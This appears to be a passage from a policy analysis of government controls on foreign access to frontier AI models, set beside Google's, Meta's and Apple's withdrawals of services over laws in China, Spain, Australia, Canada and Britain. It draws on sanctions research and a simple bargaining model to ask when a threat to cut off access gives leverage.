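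The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to comply, and never enforced it. It did not formally repeal the rule until 19 November 2026. The repeal removed the control-list entry for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The entry was therefore still in the regulations in June 2026, but Lutnick's letter did not rely on it.

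The rule that repealed it also restricts chips for overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Wiley reads this as narrowing the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS's) old position on remote access without wholly overturning it. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to export or transfer the chips, so BIS did not have to claim that remote use is itself an export, a claim it made only in its letter to Anthropic.

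Congress may settle the question with the *Remote Access Security Act*, which the House passed on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. The bill would add remote access to the activities that Commerce can license. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from somewhere other than the item's location, if the Commerce Secretary determines that the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. That would cover a French bank that uses a model on a server in Virginia and, apparently, a French engineer in California who connects to the same server. Commerce would have to keep two congressional committees informed of planned rules but would not need their approval.

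Both Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown treat the bill as a sign that Commerce does not already have this power. That inference is reasonable but not strong, since only one chamber has passed the bill and legislators sometimes write a law just to remove doubt. PolicySoup's bill-tracking page, *Remote Access Security Act*, still listed the bill as waiting in the Senate Banking Committee in August, and it does not appear to have moved since. If the bill became law, an order like the one in June would be much harder to challenge.

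The only known court challenge ended without a ruling. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its product on Fable 5. It sued in Washington on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded Commerce's powers, and dropped the case after access came back. *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane, quotes Shutzer as saying the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

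Legal doubts about the controls gave users little protection, because Anthropic obeyed at once and the controls lasted only 18 days, too short a time for a court to rule. Even if the government lacks the legal power to stop foreigners from using a model, it could stop them for weeks again unless the developer defies the order or a court acts very fast.

The US government also has not published a standard for when a model is dangerous enough to control. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two possible tests. Officials could ask whether a model adds much to what an adversary can already do with other tools, which is in effect the test that Anthropic wanted. Or they could restrict any model with a sensitive ability, even if rival models have it too. The second test would cover nearly every frontier model, but Hoefer thinks agencies may gradually adopt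 it because it is easier to apply. A serious argument for the second test is that a government cannot take a capability back once it has spread.

Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could identify the technical features that concern it and publish them in a temporary control category. Foreign customers could then at least estimate which models they might lose.

### China's draft controls

Within weeks of the American order, Beijing was also considering restrictions. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported in July that the Commerce Ministry had been meeting technology companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. People familiar with the talks said that they covered both closed and more open models, and that the limits might apply only to future releases.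 Officials also discussed treating leaks of proprietary AI technology as national security offences.

The Chinese government's next proposal was milder. On 16 October it published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls cover the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology, but exempt access through APIs, websites and apps. They also exempt technology already made public through an open-source release or an academic paper. The ministry said one purpose was to prevent misuse, and mentioned systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own.

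Public consultation closed on 15 November, but companies have had to register certain transfers of technology abroad since the day the draft came out. ChinaTechNews.com's *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that on 22 October a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas. This suggests that Beijing was willing to let open releases continue, at least from well-known companies, though it did not open a new market for DeepSeek, which foreigners could already use. Two quick registrations also reveal little about how officials would treat a much more capable model.

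The American order and the Chinese draft differ most on ordinary use:

| How foreigners get the model | US order, June 2026 | China's draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| App, website or API | Licence needed | Exempt |
| A copy in a data centre abroad | Licence needed | Covered if the model contains restricted technology, with simpler licensing for Chinese companies' own centres |
| Downloaded open weights | Not affected, as both models were closed | Exempt if already public; automatic licences for new open-source releases |

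### The consequences for countries that depend on foreign models

Under the American approach, a country can lose a service that its hospitals and banks already use. Contracts offer little protection against an order from the developer's own government. Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses and public bodies in allied countries had no contractual remedy in June.

A week before the order, a presidential memorandum told US national security agencies to make sure that no company could disable an AI system their personnel depend on. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* observes that Washington then made Anthropic disable a system that US allies depended on.

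China's draft is better for foreign users in the short term. A company in Brazil could keep using a Chinese model through an API, and Chinese developers could keep expanding abroad. The draft is less helpful to a government that wants to become independent of China, because it would control the transfer of the most advanced closed models to computers in other countries. A ministry may need Beijing's permission to run such a model in its own data centre, but not to use it on a server in China. Beijing could later end the service on that server, although there is no evidence that officials designed the draft for that purpose.

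Open weights are the main exception, and the Chinese draft would allow developers to keep releasing them. But the July talks covered open models, and in May a group of Chinese legal experts had proposed withholding the most sensitive frontier models from public release or restricting them to domestic use. If Beijing did this, other countries would keep the Chinese models they already had but lose access to the next ones.

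## What makes a threat to cut off access work?

A government threatened with the loss of its country's access to a model can refuse the demand and accept the loss, so the power to cut off access is not enough to give anyone leverage. Whether the government refuses depends on how that loss compares with what it would have to give up by complying. Research on sanctions calls the party making the threat the sender and the government receiving it the target. Here the sender can be a developer or its home state.

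### What the government weighs

A simple bargaining model needs three quantities. Let p be the chance, as the government sees it, that the sender will carry out the threat. Let C be the country's loss if that happens, and V the value the government puts on the policy that the sender wants changed. The government gives way if:

p × C > V

The loss depends on the alternatives, the length of the cutoff and the quality of the block:

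C = yearly benefit of access over the best substitute × expected length of the cutoff in years × share of use that the block really stops

Suppose, with invented numbers, that access to a model is worth €10 billion a year more to a country than the best substitute. The government expects a cutoff to last three months and to stop 60% of use. C is then 10 × 0.25 × 0.6, or €1.5 billion. If the government values its policy at €1 billion, it yields only when p exceeds two thirds. Small changes to these numbers can decide the outcome:

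| Change to the invented example | C | Government yields if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | €1.5 billion | 67% |
| A better substitute halves the yearly benefit to €5 billion | €0.75 billion | Never yields |
| Stricter identity checks stop 90% of use | €2.25 billion | 44% |
| The cutoff lasts six months | €3 billion | 33% |
| The policy is worth €2 billion to the government | €1.5 billion | Never yields |

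The quality of the substitute depends heavily on the task. Woodward and Rogoyski report a July 2026 test in which British and American government institutes compared Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model, with leading closed models. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 failed to run code of its own choosing using any of 41 recent flaws in a piece of browser software, while the most capable closed models succeeded with about 20. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have seen a smaller gap. Still, a country that used frontier models to hunt for security flaws would have lost a lot by switching to Kimi K3 that month, while one that used them to summarise documents would probably have lost much less.

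The loss from a sudden withdrawal is probably greatest in the first days, when companies find that their software has stopped working and pay engineers to connect it to another model. It then shrinks as people adapt, so the formula is too simple in treating the loss as building up evenly. Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007) found in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* that successful sanctions lasted 4.4 years on average and failed ones 8.4. They argue that time lets the target find other suppliers, build alliances and rally opinion at home, but also note that senders keep failing sanctions in place because they are reluctant to admit failure. Announcing a threat long in advance similarly weakens it by giving the government time to prepare.

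A public threat can also raise V. Pape (1997) argues in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* that nationalism often makes societies endure considerable punishment rather than give up what they see as the national interest. A minister who would have quietly amended a rule after a private conversation may be unable to once a foreign company has issued a public ultimatum.

For the threat to work, conceding must also make the cutoff less likely. If q is the chance of losing access even after a concession, the condition becomes (p − q) × C > V. In June 2026, Britain and France were equally likely to lose access whether or not they conceded (p = q), so the US order gave Washington no leverage over them, however much they lost. The same reasoning suggests that unpredictable orders from Washington weaken American developers' bargaining position, because a government that expects to lose a model anyway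 has less reason to change its laws to please the model's developer.

### When a threat to leave is credible

The value of p depends on what the sender would do after a refusal. A company choosing between obeying a rule and leaving will normally leave only if obeying would cost more than the profit it would lose by leaving, or if leaving would deter other governments from adopting similar rules.

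Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer earns €200 million a year in a country and that a new rule would cost it €50 million a year. It would still earn €150 million by staying, so a threat to leave over this rule alone is a bluff. But suppose ten other countries are considering the same rule at the same cost to the developer, and that leaving would cut the chance of each adopting it by 40 percentage points. Leaving would then give up €150 million a year but save an expected €200 million a year elsewhere (10 × €50 million × 0.4), so the threat is credible. This calculation assumes that the exit hurts the country. If users move to a rival and hardly notice, other governments will be more willing to copy the rule.

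Several predictions follow about which markets companies actually leave:

- Companies should leave small markets more often than large ones, because some costs of a rule, such as redesigning a product, do not shrink with the number of customers. Fines based on worldwide revenue have the same effect.
- They should drop single products more often than whole countries, as Google did with its news service in Spain and Meta with news in Canada.
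- They should react strongly to the first country that adopts a rule others might copy, even if it is a minor market.
- In large markets they should mostly delay products or remove features, which costs much less than leaving.

While chips are scarce, AI developers may be more willing than other technology companies to leave a country. Woodward and Rogoyski describe serious shortages of AI chips and memory, and a developer that cannot serve all its customers can leave one country and sell the freed capacity elsewhere. But customers who move to a rival may never come back.

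A company often loses least by leaving markets where it has few users, but its departure does little damage there. The threat is most powerful where people benefit greatly from a service but pay little for it. An example would be a country where millions of people use a free chatbot but few businesses pay for the service, provided that no rival offered something similar for free.

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) helps explain why companies threaten to leave more often than they leave. When an organisation gets worse, its customers or members can go elsewhere (exit) or stay and complain (voice). Complaints have more influence when the people making them could leave, but people who have already left have little influence. Loyalty delays exit and gives complaints time to work. Hirschman was writing about customers and members, but his reasoning also applies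 to companies that bargain with governments. A developer's voice consists of lobbying, lawsuits and responses to consultations, all of which are weaker once it has no local customers or staff.

A home state's threat to order a cutoff is more credible than a company's because the officials who decide do not lose the sales, but the state still loses in other ways. In late 2024, an analysis by the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, described a "strategy of leverage" in which the United States would use AI exports to win geopolitical and technological concessions. It also set out the objection that American companies could lose market share to foreign rivals, as may have happened after US controls on commercial satellites.

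Target governments may be able to make a cutoff more damaging to the country that imposes it. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that Australia should use its critical minerals and renewable energy to gain influence in the AI supply chain. If American developers came to depend on Australian supplies, the US government would have more to lose from cutting Australia off.

### Why a home state has more leverage than a developer

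A single developer's threat usually puts little at stake, because a country that loses one American model can turn to another that may be almost as good. If the US government cuts off all American models at once, the best substitute is a Chinese, domestic or old model. The yearly benefit over the best substitute is then much larger, and so is C.

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman 2019) gives a general explanation of this kind of power. International networks for money and information tend to develop hubs through which most traffic passes. A state with legal authority over a hub can collect information from the traffic (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). To do either, the state needs domestic institutions that allow it to give the necessary orders, as well as hubs on its territory.

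In 2019, Farrell and Newman found that the United States and its allies, if they agreed, could use the messaging system for international bank payments both to collect information and to cut other states off. On the internet, Washington could collect information without its allies' consent, but it lacked the institutions to demand that other states be cut off. Control over frontier AI is now closer to control over payments. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the United States and China together hold about 90% of the computing power behind frontier systems. The order of June 2026 also showed that Washington could make a developer comply without its allies' agreement.

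Older research on one-sided dependence looked mainly at pairs of countries. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, traces this work back to Hirschman, who wrote about trade as a source of national power. Drezner explains that a country can escape dependence on a single partner more easily than it can leave a whole network. A European ministry that replaces Claude with Gemini still depends on decisions in Washington.

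It is less clear how long this power will last. Drezner argues that chokepoints are more durable where technology requires huge fixed investments, but fragile in industries open to disruptive innovation. Frontier AI has both features. Only a few companies can afford to train the best models, but rivals can catch up within months.

AI models are also easier to leave than a payment network in one respect. A bank that leaves the common messaging system can no longer use it to reach other banks, but it can change its AI model without other banks having to change theirs.

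Using a chokepoint can also destroy it. According to Drezner, China appears to have succeeded in coercing Japan by withholding rare-earth minerals in 2010, but doing so weakened China's power to coerce in the long term. Fear of dependence can be enough to make governments build alternatives, as Europe did with its Galileo navigation satellites, so that it would not have to rely on American GPS.

### Why allies concede more readily than rivals

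Sanctions succeed more often against friends than against adversaries. Hufbauer and colleagues rated relations between sender and target before each dispute and found at least partial success in 46% of cases where relations were cordial, 33% where they were neutral and 19% where they were antagonistic. Seven of the nine successes against antagonists also involved military force or the threat of it. The difference is partly because friends trade more with each other and therefore have more to lose.

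Drezner (2003) gives another reason in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*. A target that expects many future conflicts with the sender fears that conceding now will weaken it in the next one. In the bargaining model, this fear adds to V. An ally that regards the dispute as a one-off can concede and lose little beyond the concession itself, while a rival may refuse even a small demand because it expects a larger one to follow.

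This is a good reason to expect the United States to have more leverage over Britain or Japan than over China, even aside from allies' greater use of American models. But the advantage can fade, because allies that come to expect repeated threats have the same reason as rivals to resist the first one.

A similar problem may limit what developers can get from large regulators. The European Commission can expect to deal with the same few companies over many laws. If it drops one rule because a company threatens to leave, it invites the same threat over the next one.

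### Why successful threats are rarely carried out

If both sides could judge p, C and V accurately, nobody would ever impose a sanction. In Drezner's account, the sender makes a demand and a threat, the target complies or refuses, and after a refusal the sender either backs down or imposes the sanction. If the target believes the threat and would rather concede than suffer the sanction, it concedes at once. If the sender expects a refusal and would lose more than it gained by imposing the sanction, it makes no threat.

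Sanctions happen anyway, partly because each side has to guess how determined the other is, and the target has an incentive to exaggerate how much it values its policy. In other cases, both sides know the stakes but expect so many future conflicts that neither will give way. In both cases, the sanctions people observe are disproportionately the ones that were unlikely to work. This is the selection problem in sanctions research, and it means a list of famous cutoffs can make threats look weaker than they are.

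Drezner tested the idea on 195 US disputes with other countries over trade barriers, labour standards and environmental rules. These disputes were useful because American law required officials to make many of the threats formally, which left a record even when no sanction followed. In 69% of the disputes, the United States never imposed a sanction.

| Subject of the US demand | Success when only threatened | Success when imposed |
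|---|---|---|
| Trade barriers | 56% of 71 | 33% of 15 |
| Labour standards | 58% of 26 | 0% of 7 |
| Environmental rules | 92% of 38 | 53% of 38 |
| All | 67% of 135 | 42% of 60 |

The difference for trade barriers taken alone is not statistically significant, but the pattern is the same in all three groups.

For AI, the most effective threats may therefore be private warnings that a product will not come to a country if a bill passes. The government has reason to keep such a warning quiet to avoid looking weak, and the company to avoid looking like a bully. But this secrecy does not mean that there are many hidden successes, because a government that softens a bill after meeting a developer may have been persuaded by ordinary arguments about cost. Drezner also points out that senders may never voice threats they expect to fail, which would make threats look more effective than they are.

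### How often sanctions succeed

The most widely cited estimate is that about a third of sanctions work. Hufbauer and colleagues found at least partial success in 70 of 204 observations (34%), drawn from 174 cases between 1914 and 2000. Some cases count more than once because they had several goals or targets.

In the study, sanctions succeeded in 51% of cases with modest demands, such as the release of a political prisoner, and in about 30% of attempts to change a government or a major policy. Each case received two marks from 1 to 4, one for how far the sender got what it wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed. A case counted as a success if the two marks multiplied to 9 or more, so a success may mean no more than that sanctions made a modest contribution to a goal the sender partly achieved.

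Pape re-examined 115 cases from an earlier edition of the same study, which had claimed 40 successes, and accepted only five. To count as a success, a case had to meet three conditions:

- the target conceded a significant part of the demand;
- the sender threatened or imposed sanctions before the target changed its behaviour;
- no other explanation was more credible.

Of the 35 rejected successes, Pape attributed 18 to military force, including coups and assassinations, and found no meaningful concession in eight. Six were commercial disputes, and three were impossible to decide. That leaves a success rate of just over 4%, usually rounded to 5%. Kimberly Elliott, who co-wrote the original study, defended its findings the following year, and Pape replied in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*.

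Much of the gap arises because the two sides asked different questions. Pape asked what sanctions achieve by themselves, so he gave them no credit when force was the better explanation. Hufbauer and colleagues asked whether sanctions had helped. Pape's question is more relevant to a developer, which has no army to back up its economic pressure. But Pape deliberately left out commercial disputes. Under his definitions, an American threat against China over human rights is a sanction, while one over copyright is part of a trade war. The 5% figure is therefore of little use for predicting whether a company could get a privacy or copyright rule changed.

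Neither study could do much about the selection problem, since only five of the 116 cases in the earlier edition had ended at the threat stage. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi 2014) covers 1,412 cases, of which 567 (40%) never went beyond threats. The target gave in partly or fully in 27% of all cases. The rate rises to 56% if negotiated settlements count as successes and cases with no known outcome are left out.

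By this broader definition, 262 of the 576 successes came at the threat stage. If all unresolved cases count as failures, threats alone succeeded about 46% of the time and imposed sanctions about 37%. Threats still have an advantage, but it is much smaller than in Drezner's data.

| Study | What it covers | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hufbauer and colleagues | Sanctions for foreign policy goals, nearly all imposed | 34% |
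| Pape | An earlier version of the same cases, without credit for force or trade disputes | About 5% |
| Drezner | US threats and sanctions over trade, labour and environmental rules | 67% if only threatened, 42% if imposed |
| Morgan and colleagues | Threats and sanctions by any state, including trade disputes | 27% to 56%, depending on the definition |

Drezner's disputes are the closest match for a developer's demand that a country change a regulation, but a developer would probably succeed less often. In those disputes, the US government could close the world's largest market to the target's exports and often lost little by doing so. A developer that leaves a country gives up its sales there, and its rivals may stay. Morgan and colleagues found that sanctions by several states together succeeded 51% of the time, compared with 31% for sanctions by a single state. Several developers acting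 together would also be more threatening than one, but an agreement among competitors to boycott a country could well break competition law.

Researchers also disagree about how much the success of sanctions depends on the economic harm they do. In Hufbauer and colleagues' data, sanctions with modest goals cost the target 2.6% of national income on average when they succeeded and 1.1% when they failed. According to *Using the Carrot as the Stick*, Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues (2013) found in *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness* that threats of severe costs were far more effective than other threats. Pape found no statistically significant link between economic loss and success.

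The hypothetical cutoff worth €1.5 billion would cost a country with an economy of €500 billion only 0.3% of its yearly income, well below even the average for failed sanctions. A loss that small does not rule out success, since the target's economic loss was nil or negligible in four of the five cases that Pape accepted as successes. Most of the demands in those cases were minor, such as keeping three convicted murderers in prison in El Salvador, and the governments may have had little desire to refuse them.

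## What did Google, Meta and Apple gain by withdrawing services?

Technology companies that withdraw a service because of a law are a closer parallel to AI developers than states that impose sanctions are. Google, Meta and Apple made five well-known withdrawals of this kind between 2010 and 2025. Each time, the company dropped one product or feature and kept other business in the country. Only Australia changed its law quickly in response, and it has since passed a tougher one.

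### Google search in mainland China

Google opened a Chinese search site, Google.cn, in January 2006 and agreed to filter its results as the Chinese government required. Some searches returned nothing, and others showed a notice that some results had been withheld because of local law, according to the Internet Governance Project, an academic research group. On 12 January 2010, Google (2010) announced that it would no longer censor the site. It had discovered a cyberattack from China that targeted Google and more than twenty other US companies, and evidence that outsiders were routinely reading the Gmail accounts of dozens of human rights activists. Google said it would ask the government whether it could legally run an unfiltered search engine. The announcement was therefore partly an attempt at leverage, although Google also presented it as a matter of principle and accepted that it might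 have to close the site.

On 22 March 2010, Google began sending visitors to its uncensored Chinese-language site in Hong Kong. It kept its other services in mainland China, according to a Wall Street Journal report in China Digital Times' *Google Stops Censoring in China (Updated)* (2010). In the post announcing the move, *A new approach to China* (2010), Google said Chinese officials had called self-censorship a non-negotiable legal requirement.

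The government kept its rule and threatened to revoke the licence Google needed to operate its Chinese website. In June Google replaced the automatic redirect with a page that linked to the Hong Kong site, as Index on Censorship's *Google adopt “new approach” in Chinese censorship battle* (2010) reported. The government then renewed the licence, so the only concession came from Google. By the end of 2014 China was blocking nearly all of Google's services.

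Google.cn had never offered Chinese users uncensored results, and China's national filter went on blocking many results from Hong Kong. But users did lose a strong competitor to Baidu, the largest Chinese search engine. Market researchers put Google's share of Chinese searches at about a third at the end of 2009 and about a fifth a year later. Google stopped acting as a censor but gave up much of its position in a huge market. It may have come to regret that loss, since journalists revealed in 2018 that it was developing a new censored search engine for China, which it later abandoned.

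### Google News in Spain

In 2014 Spain passed a copyright reform that required news aggregators, which gather headlines and short extracts from many publishers, to pay for the extracts. Publishers could not waive the fee even if they wanted the traffic. Google closed its Spanish news site that December, but its search engine kept linking to Spanish newspapers. The news site carried no advertising, so closing it cost Google little.

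Spain kept the compulsory fee for almost seven years. In November 2021, when it had to rewrite its law to follow a new EU copyright directive, it dropped the fee and let publishers negotiate with platforms individually. Google News returned in June 2022. Google got the change it wanted, but the directive probably contributed more to it than the closure did. The closure may still have influenced the details, since Spain could perhaps have followed the directive with a law that Google still disliked.

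Two studies measured what Spanish publishers lost. *The Impact of Aggregators on Internet News Consumption* (Athey, Mobius and Pal, 2021) drew on the browsing records of more than 100,000 people in Spain who used Microsoft products and had agreed to share their data. It compared Google News users with a "synthetic control group", a weighted mix of similar people who did not use Google News. After Google News closed, its former users read about 20% less news overall and viewed 10% fewer pages on publishers' own sites. They read less breaking and hard news, and less about subjects that their favourite papers covered badly.

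In *What Do News Aggregators Do?*, Calzada and Gil looked at the publishers instead. They used a difference-in-differences design, comparing the change at Spanish outlets with the change over the same period at outlets unaffected by the closure. Daily visits to the Spanish outlets fell by 8% to 14%.

The two results are less alike than they look because they cover different groups of readers. The 10% fall applies only to people who had used Google News. If they were a fifth of all readers, total page views would have dropped by only about 2%. Calzada and Gil found a much larger fall across all visitors. Some of the gap could arise because they measured visits rather than page views, and someone who goes straight to a favourite paper may read several articles in one visit. Both studies found that Google News brought publishers more readers than it took away.

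The uneven losses also help explain why the law lasted. In an earlier version of the study, Athey and colleagues found that small publishers suffered most of the damage, while large ones saw no significant change in overall traffic. The association of large daily newspapers had supported the fee. The publishers with the most political influence therefore had little reason to ask for its repeal.

Germany had a similar law, but it let publishers waive payment. In autumn 2014, Google told them to do so or lose their extracts. Axel Springer, one of the biggest publishers, refused for some of its sites, and Calzada and Gil estimate that visits to its outlets fell by 8%. Springer gave in after about two weeks. It could end its losses by waiving payment, but a small Spanish publisher didn't have that option unless the government changed the law.

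### Meta's news block in Australia

In early 2021 Australia's parliament was considering a law to make Google and Facebook (now Meta) negotiate payments with news publishers. If talks failed, an arbitrator would choose between the two sides' final offers. Google threatened in January to close its search engine in Australia, then signed deals with several large publishers instead. On 18 February Facebook stopped Australians from seeing or sharing news on its main platform.

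Five days later the government agreed to amend the bill. The law would apply only to platforms the Treasurer designated, and the Treasurer would now have to consider a platform's existing deals with publishers and give it a month's notice before designating it. Mediation would also come before arbitration. Facebook restored news on 26 February, after parliament had passed the amended bill. No Treasurer ever designated either company.

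The block was too short to do publishers much measurable damage. But it briefly removed the Facebook pages of health departments, emergency services and charities, just as Australia was starting to vaccinate people against COVID-19. Facebook called their removal a mistake.

Publishers also gained from the settlement, since Facebook and Google then signed deals with them reportedly worth over A$200 million a year in total. But most of Facebook's deals ran for three years, and in March 2024 Meta said it would not renew them. The government could have designated Meta under the law then, but Meta could have escaped the law by blocking news again.

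In August 2026 parliament removed that option. The News Bargaining Incentive puts a 2.5% levy on the Australian advertising revenue of search and social media companies that earn over A$250 million from it, whether or not they carry news (Stan, 2026, *Meta, Google, TikTok, and LinkedIn now face an Australian news law*). A platform can reduce its bill, potentially to nothing, by making deals with at least eight news businesses. Deals with large publishers count for 150% of their value, and deals with smaller ones for 200%.

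A platform with A$400 million in advertising revenue would owe A$10 million under the 2.5% levy. It could cancel that with about A$6.7 million in deals with large publishers or A$5 million in deals with small ones, so paying publishers is cheaper than paying the levy. No single deal can cancel more than a quarter of the levy. To avoid both payments, Meta would have to stop selling advertising in Australia, and no company would give up all that revenue to escape a 2.5% levy.

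Meta has turned to trade law instead. It called the proposal "grossly unfair" (The Straits Times, *Meta lashes out at Australia’s bid to make tech giants pay publishers*, 2026). In June, Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta accuses Australia of breaching trade pact over news bargaining tax* that Meta had also argued that the levy breached the US-Australia free trade agreement and could provoke an American response. By the end of August, some US Republicans were calling for retaliation against Australia (Gao, *Why some US Republicans want to punish Australia over new charges*, 2026).

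### Meta's news block in Canada

Canada's Online News Act, passed in June 2023 and modelled on the Australian law, requires Google and Meta to compensate publishers for news on their platforms. Meta began blocking news on Facebook and Instagram that August, before the act took effect, and the block was still in place in November 2026. Meta doesn't have to pay publishers if its platforms carry no news, so the block saves it money even if Canada never changes the law.

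The Canadian government kept the Online News Act and stopped buying advertisements from Meta. It was more flexible with Google, which had threatened to remove Canadian news links from its search engine but never did. In November 2023 Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year in exchange for an exemption from bargaining with publishers individually. Officials had earlier estimated that the act would cost Google C$172 million a year and Meta C$62 million, so Google's threat won it a large discount.

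The Media Ecosystem Observatory, a research project at McGill University and the University of Toronto, counted reactions to Canadian news outlets' social media posts before and after the block. After a year, the outlets had lost 85% of their engagement on Facebook and Instagram. Other platforms did not make up for the loss, and total engagement fell by 43%. About 30% of the local outlets previously active on social media had become inactive. Only about a fifth of Canadians knew about the block.

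These figures measure a drop in attention on social media, not in readers or income. A before-and-after count also has no control group, so we can't separate the block's effect from that of other changes, such as Meta's general move away from news. But a fall of 85% is too large for those changes to explain most of it. Local outlets probably suffered more than national ones because fewer readers go directly to their websites.

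Taxpayers have since taken over much of the cost of supporting journalism. *From Making Web Giants Pay to Paying Media Giants* (Geist, 2026) argues that Canada's 2026 budget largely abandoned the idea of making large platforms pay and instead provided about C$1.5 billion in public support for culture and news. Around C$500 million of that is for journalism tax credits.

The government may also be ready to exempt Meta from the act. Politico reported in November 2026 that the two sides had been close to a deal before trade talks between Canada and the United States collapsed in August. Under the terms reported in BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says discussions with Meta 'confidential' following reports of possible deal* (2026), Meta would get the exemption in return for restoring news, pursuing commercial deals with publishers and funding two positions at the body that distributes Google's money.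 The responsible minister, Marc Miller, refused to discuss the talks with Meta.

*Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act* (MediaPolicy.ca, 2026), a blog post sharply critical of Meta, points out that the company would owe publishers nothing under the act. The commercial deals would cover news that Meta was likely to buy anyway for its AI products, and Meta could choose which publishers to pay. The story rests on one anonymous official, and the head of a Canadian publishers' association told the blog that nobody who really knows about the trade talks is speaking. Meta had an interest in making a deal look close. Its Canadian policy director had said earlier that month that the trade talks would "very likely" settle the dispute. *Meta Pressures Canadian Government to Modify or Lift Online News Act* (Heer, 2026) interprets that remark as a pressure tactic.

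### Apple's encrypted backups in Britain

In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that the British government had secretly ordered Apple to keep the ability to read customers' iCloud data. The order was a technical capability notice, which requires a company to maintain the means to help investigators. It conflicted with Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that keeps the encryption keys for backups, photos and notes on the user's devices, so Apple cannot read that data even if it receives a warrant.

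Apple removed the option for new British users that month. Those who already had it will have to turn it off at some point to keep their iCloud accounts, but by November 2026 Apple had set no deadline, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026). Users outside Britain can still use it. Apple says on its support page that 15 other categories of iCloud data remain encrypted end to end by default, in Britain as elsewhere. Most British customers had never turned the option on, but journalists, activists and others with good reason to fear hackers lost the strongest protection Apple offered for their backups.

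Martin (2026) notes in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* that Apple appears to have effectively complied with the order by removing the feature, so the withdrawal was more compliance than resistance. Without the feature, Apple holds the keys to most of its British customers' backups and can hand over the contents when the law requires. Apple still gained something important, because it did not have to weaken the feature for customers in other countries.

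The British government did narrow its demand. The order covered iCloud users anywhere in the world, according to an August 2025 court filing reported in Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*. The government reportedly withdrew that order and issued a second one, which appears to cover only British users. American pressure is the most likely reason, as Apple's withdrawal in Britain did not make a worldwide order less attractive. Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, expressed "grave concern" and ordered a legal review, and President Trump compared the demand to something one hears about in China. American officials objected mainly to Britain getting access to Americans' data, and Britain seems to have dropped that part of the demand.

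Apple is now challenging the second notice in court. Liberty, a British civil rights group, received notice of the new complaint in August (Liberty, 2026). On 19 November the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears certain national security cases, confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice. It has not decided whether the notice is lawful and expects to hear that question in the first half of 2027. Apple argues that the law does not let ministers regulate the security features a company offers. A government spokesperson replied that decisions about public safety should be made by elected governments and judges, "not in the boardrooms of technology companies".

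### Why Australia amended its law and Canada did not

Australia and Canada faced the same threat from the same company over similar laws, so comparing them gives the best available evidence of what makes such a threat work.

| | Australia, 2021 | Canada, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Stage of the law when Meta blocked news | Still before parliament | Passed, but not yet in force |
| How the law reached a platform | The Treasurer had to designate it | It applied to any platform that met set criteria, unless the regulator exempted it |
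| What Meta would accept | Making its own deals with publishers | No payment for news links |
| Google's position | Signed its main deals around the time of the block | Settled about four months after the block began |
| First result | Amendments in five days | No change for Meta |

The timing of the two blocks made a difference. Australian ministers could amend a bill that parliament was still debating, and the Treasurer's discretion let them spare Facebook without giving up the law. The Canadian government would have had to retreat from an act it had just passed. But Canada accommodated Google months after passing the act, so its law still allowed for compromise.

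Google's payments to publishers are a less convincing explanation of why Australia conceded to Facebook and Canada refused to concede to Meta, because they could have encouraged either response. In Australia, Google's deals meant that large publishers were already being paid, which might have made ministers more willing to make concessions to Facebook. In Canada, Google's C$100 million a year might have made it easier for the government to do without Meta. The Google deals do show that both governments would trade exemptions for payments to publishers. Facebook accepted such a trade in 2021, and Meta rejected one in 2023.

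So the main change was probably in what Meta wanted. Its refusal in 2024 to renew the deals it had made in Australia in 2021, under the same law, supports this. News was never a large part of Facebook. Meta put it at less than 4% of what users saw in their feeds in 2021 and less than 3% in 2024. But between those dates, Meta closed its dedicated news sections in several countries and stopped treating publishers as partners worth paying.

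Meta also had more reason to worry about precedent by 2023, because Canada had copied Australia's law and other governments were considering similar ones. Paying in Canada would have encouraged those governments, so Meta's withdrawal of news showed them that they might get nothing. This fits the bargaining model's prediction that companies react strongly when a rule starts to spread, but we can't tell from the two cases how much this motive mattered compared with Meta's loss of interest in news.

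Harm to the public doesn't explain the difference either. In Australia, Facebook's block removed health pages during a pandemic. The Canadian block coincided with severe wildfires, and evacuees could not share news reports on Facebook. Both governments strongly condemned the company, but only Australia compromised.

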